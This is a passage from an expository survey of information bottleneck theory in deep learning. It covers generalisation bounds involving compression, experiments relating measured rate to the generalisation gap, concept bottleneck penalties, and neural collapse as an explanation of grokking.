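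Tishby and Zaslavsky applied these results to deep networks in 2015. The guarantee is too weak for a representation as complex as the raw input, so they argued that the hidden layers have to compress it, and concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." This does not follow, because a representation may generalise well even if it is too complex for the guarantee to be useful.

The theorems also apply poorly to networks. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2^24,576 possible values, so a limit that grows with |X| is useless for any real training set. The limit in the first theorem does not depend on |X|, but the theorem requires an encoder chosen without the sample, and a network learns its encoder from the sample. Fresh data would meet this requirement, but it could also be used to measure the test error directly.

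The theorems also concern information rather than classification error. Shamir and colleagues connect the two for documents, where a classifier sees many words from the same class and its error rate falls exponentially with the number of words. A classifier that sees a single image doesn't have many samples to average over in this way.

### When the encoder learns from the same data

A later conjecture concerns the generalisation gap directly. Shwartz-Ziv argues in the 2021 thesis that the gap falls exponentially as the rate falls. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, write the conjecture for n training examples as

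gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / (2n)].

A representation T with a rate of R bits behaves roughly as if it had 2^R values, and a classifier that uses only T has to learn one label for each value. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the generalisation gap is 2 percentage points at a rate of 5 bits and 10 points at 10 bits. At 17 bits the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer constrains the gap.

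In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) proved a version for inputs with low entropy and two labels. It requires about 2^(6H(X)/ε) / ε² examples for a generalisation gap of at most ε, so the exponent depends on ε as well as on the entropy. They showed that this dependence on ε is unavoidable, because a variable with low entropy can still have a huge number of rare values. Suppose one value has probability 0.98 and the other 2 per cent is spread evenly over 2^93 values, each with its own random label. The entropy is only 2 bits, but no realistic training set contains more than a tiny fraction of the rare values. The classifier has to guess on the rest, which lowers its accuracy by one percentage point.

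Learned encoders cause a more serious problem. Suppose an encoder's output T is 1 for every training input labelled 1, and 0 for everything else. If the two labels are equally common and the training inputs are a negligible share of all inputs, T is almost always 0 and its rate is close to zero. The classifier makes no errors on the training set but is wrong half the time on new data. The conjecture would limit the gap between these error rates to less than one percentage point. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that limiting the information in the representation cannot guarantee generalisation when the network learns its features from the training data. Shwartz-Ziv also acknowledges in his thesis that the encoder depends on the training data.

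Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the guarantee in two steps. For an encoder chosen without the training set, they proved that the gap is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√[(I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n].

The information appears directly in this limit, whereas it is in an exponent in the conjectured one. Going from 10 to 13 bits multiplies the main term of the conjectured limit by 2.8, but the main term of this one by at most 1.14. A representation that keeps everything about the label can have zero I(X;T|Y), called the superfluous information or redundancy error, but its rate cannot be zero.

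For an encoder φ learned from the training set S, the limit becomes

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n].

The new term, I(φ;S), measures how much information the encoder contains about the examples it was trained on. The memorising encoder above has a low rate but contains at least on the order of n bits about its training set, so the guarantee becomes useless, as it should. In a deep network, I(φ;S) grows from layer to layer because more of the weights belong to the encoder, while I(X;T|Y) falls. The theorem applies to every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the tightest bound.

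The theorem also limits how freely the bins can be chosen. Coarser bins lower the measured information, but the bound on the generalisation gap must then include twice the largest change in the loss that the binning can cause. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to limit the gap, but not a necessary one.

### Do the bounds predict the gap?

In their first experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, and kept the 180 that fitted the training set reasonably well. They held the estimated rate at about half of its usual value to see whether the other quantities still predicted the generalisation gap. The correlation with the gap was 0.38 for I(X;T|Y), 0.02 for the encoder's information about the training set, and 0.41 for the sum of the two after the encoder term was rescaled to the same average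 size as I(X;T|Y). The unscaled sum, which is the one in the theorem, has a correlation of 0.02 because the encoder term dominates it.

The second experiment used 540 image classifiers trained on 15,000-image subsets of CIFAR-10, with different sizes, batch sizes and penalties on large weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, repeated the design with another measure, the prequential regret. They divided the training set into 40 blocks, trained a network on the blocks so far, and recorded how many bits it needed to encode the labels of the next block. The regret is the total over all blocks minus the bits that the final network needs for the same labels. These are the correlations with the generalisation gap in the loss:

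| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Whole network's information about its training set | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| I(X;T\|Y) plus encoder term, lowest layer | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Prequential regret | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Compression accompanies a small generalisation gap in these networks. Adding the encoder term improves the linear correlation, but the average rate alone ranks the networks just as well as the sum of the two. These results don't show what causes the small gap, because the experimenters varied the weight penalty and the network size, and either can change both the gap and the measured information.

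Yang and colleagues also connect the two kinds of compression. The information an encoder contains about its training set is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most the average length of any code that describes them. A network whose weights have a short description therefore has a small encoder term.

The success of the regret is weaker evidence for compression than it seems, because most of the regret is the loss of partly trained networks on labels they have not yet seen, which is close to a direct measure of generalisation. The theorem that turns the regret into a guarantee is also too weak to ever rule out an error on every test example. Its bound includes the length of a description of the split into m training and n test examples, and this term alone is large enough to cause the problem. If a network misclassifies exactly n examples, the chance that a random split puts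 them all in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits, and the theorem excludes only outcomes less likely than that.

### Compression without better accuracy

The ReLU networks that Saxe and colleagues trained did well on new data without a measured compression phase. Critics could blame the estimator for that result, so Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, chose networks in which the information is finite and can be estimated from small samples. Each unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 0 or 1, and nearly all the layers they analysed had at most ten units. Such a layer has no more than 1,024 activation patterns, few enough to estimate their frequencies from 10,000 test images. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on the 2017 task and three sets of images, with penalties on large weights ranging from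 zero to very strong.

Most networks compressed, and in a large majority the final rate was at least 25 per cent below its peak. But a lower rate did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Across 19 combinations of data set, architecture and layer, the rank correlation between final rate and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. It was positive in 12 of the 19, including every layer of the network trained on the 2017 task, although two of those layers were slightly too wide for reliable estimates.

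Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a representation can lose information in two ways. It can drop details that do not matter for the label, or it can become uninformative about the label too, as happens when a strong penalty stops the network from fitting the data. The rate falls in both cases but relevance falls only in the second, so a fall in the rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Their explanation does not cover every case, since in one group of networks a stronger penalty raised the rate and lowered the accuracy.

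The kind of information a language model keeps also predicts how well it performs. Conklin and colleagues estimated how much the activations of 47 models reveal about which texts people prefer, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance.

### Adding a compression penalty

Deliberately changing compression gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished networks. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, did this with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts. The concept layer often carries information about the image that is unrelated to the named concepts. Galliamov and colleagues penalised the mutual information between the image and the concept layer.

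One version of the penalty raised test accuracy on photographs of birds in all seven types of model, by 0.5 to 4.7 percentage points. Two types gained about six points on a set of photographs of objects. The same penalty raised accuracy on photographs of animals in four types and lowered it in three, by at most half a point.

This is evidence that explicit compression can improve accuracy, at least in models that pass everything through a layer of named concepts, but it does not show that compression in ordinary training has this effect. On the bird photographs, an unrestricted network without the penalty reached 92 per cent accuracy, while the best concept model with the penalty reached 78 per cent. The results also give accuracy but not the generalisation gap, so the penalty may have helped the models fit the task instead of narrowing the gap.

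### Neural collapse and grokking

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, propose that compression and generalisation go together because both follow from a change in the geometry of the last hidden layer. In neural collapse, which often appears late in training, the activations of training examples in the same class move towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible. Sakamoto and Sato focus on the within-class variance V, the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of its class. They scale the activations so that the longest has length 1, and compute V over all possible inputs, including those outside the training set.

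Their first theorem limits the classification error. For two classes whose means both lie at distance d from the boundary between them, and with the same V in both classes, the error is at most

1 / (1 + d²/V).

If d = 0.5, this is 3.8 per cent at V = 0.01 and 1 per cent at V = 0.0025. Tighter clusters leave fewer inputs on the wrong side of the boundary.

Their second theorem limits the superfluous information I(X;T|Y). As in earlier work, they add a little Gaussian noise to the activations to make the information finite. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, then

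I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats.

The divergence between a Gaussian centred on an activation and one centred on the class mean is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². At σ = 0.1, reducing V from 0.01 to 0.0025 therefore lowers the information limit from 0.72 to 0.18 bits. A smaller V tightens both limits, so compression need not be the cause of the lower error. The information limit also depends on the chosen noise, and is a hundred times higher at σ = 0.01.

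Training can reduce the variance only on the examples the network sees. According to a third theorem, the difference between the variance on the training set and the variance over all inputs shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class, and grows with the size of the weight matrices. Like the encoder term in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, the weight factor is needed because a network that memorises its training set can collapse the training examples to a point and still scatter new ones.

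The last theorem shows that gradient descent, with learning rate η and a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, fits the training set after about (1/η) log(1/ε₁) steps, where ε₁ is the remaining loss. The within-class variance on the training set becomes small after about (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂) steps, where ε₂ is the target for this second process. With λ = 0.01, collapse may take about a hundred times as long as fitting. The proof assumes a squared loss, layers that narrow, smooth activation functions and specially chosen starting weights. It guarantees collapse by the later time but does not rule out earlier collapse.

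Sakamoto and Sato use this delay to explain grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, and its test accuracy rises only much later. On this account, the network fits the training set early, and the gradual collapse afterwards moves new examples to the correct side of the boundary.

They tested this with a four-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits, starting from weights eight times larger than usual to produce grokking. After 100,000 steps, the network classified all the training examples and 88 per cent of the test examples correctly. Over five random starts for each strength of weight penalty, the within-class variance fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted the training set. A stronger penalty made both changes happen earlier.

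The estimated superfluous information also fell earlier with a stronger penalty, though at the two strongest settings it fell slightly after the variance did. Some of the information estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. A measure of dependence that does not estimate information gave the same pattern.

These experiments varied the weight penalty, which may improve generalisation in ways that do not involve collapse. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) changed the collapse directly by training an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an extra term that rewarded spread within classes and small distances between class means. The clusters became steadily looser during training, yet training and validation accuracy stayed the same as without the term. Tight clusters are therefore not necessary for good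 accuracy. This is compatible with Sakamoto and Sato's first theorem, which shows that a small V is enough for a low error, not that it is required. Han and colleagues did not measure mutual information, so their test bears on compression only through clustering.

They argue that flatness matters more. A solution is flat if small changes in its weights hardly change the training loss. When they penalised flat solutions throughout training, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60 per cent instead of about 78. In a separate run, they removed the penalty at epoch 200 and accuracy recovered. The penalty conflicts with the ordinary training loss, as they acknowledge, so some of the damage may come from obstructing training in general. They also report that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve accuracy much.

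Han and colleagues found a different order of events in their own grokking experiment, which trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic. The training examples began to cluster while the network was still memorising, before its accuracy on new examples rose. Sakamoto and Sato's third theorem allows for this, since training examples can cluster well before new ones do. Clustering on the training set is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has begun to generalise.
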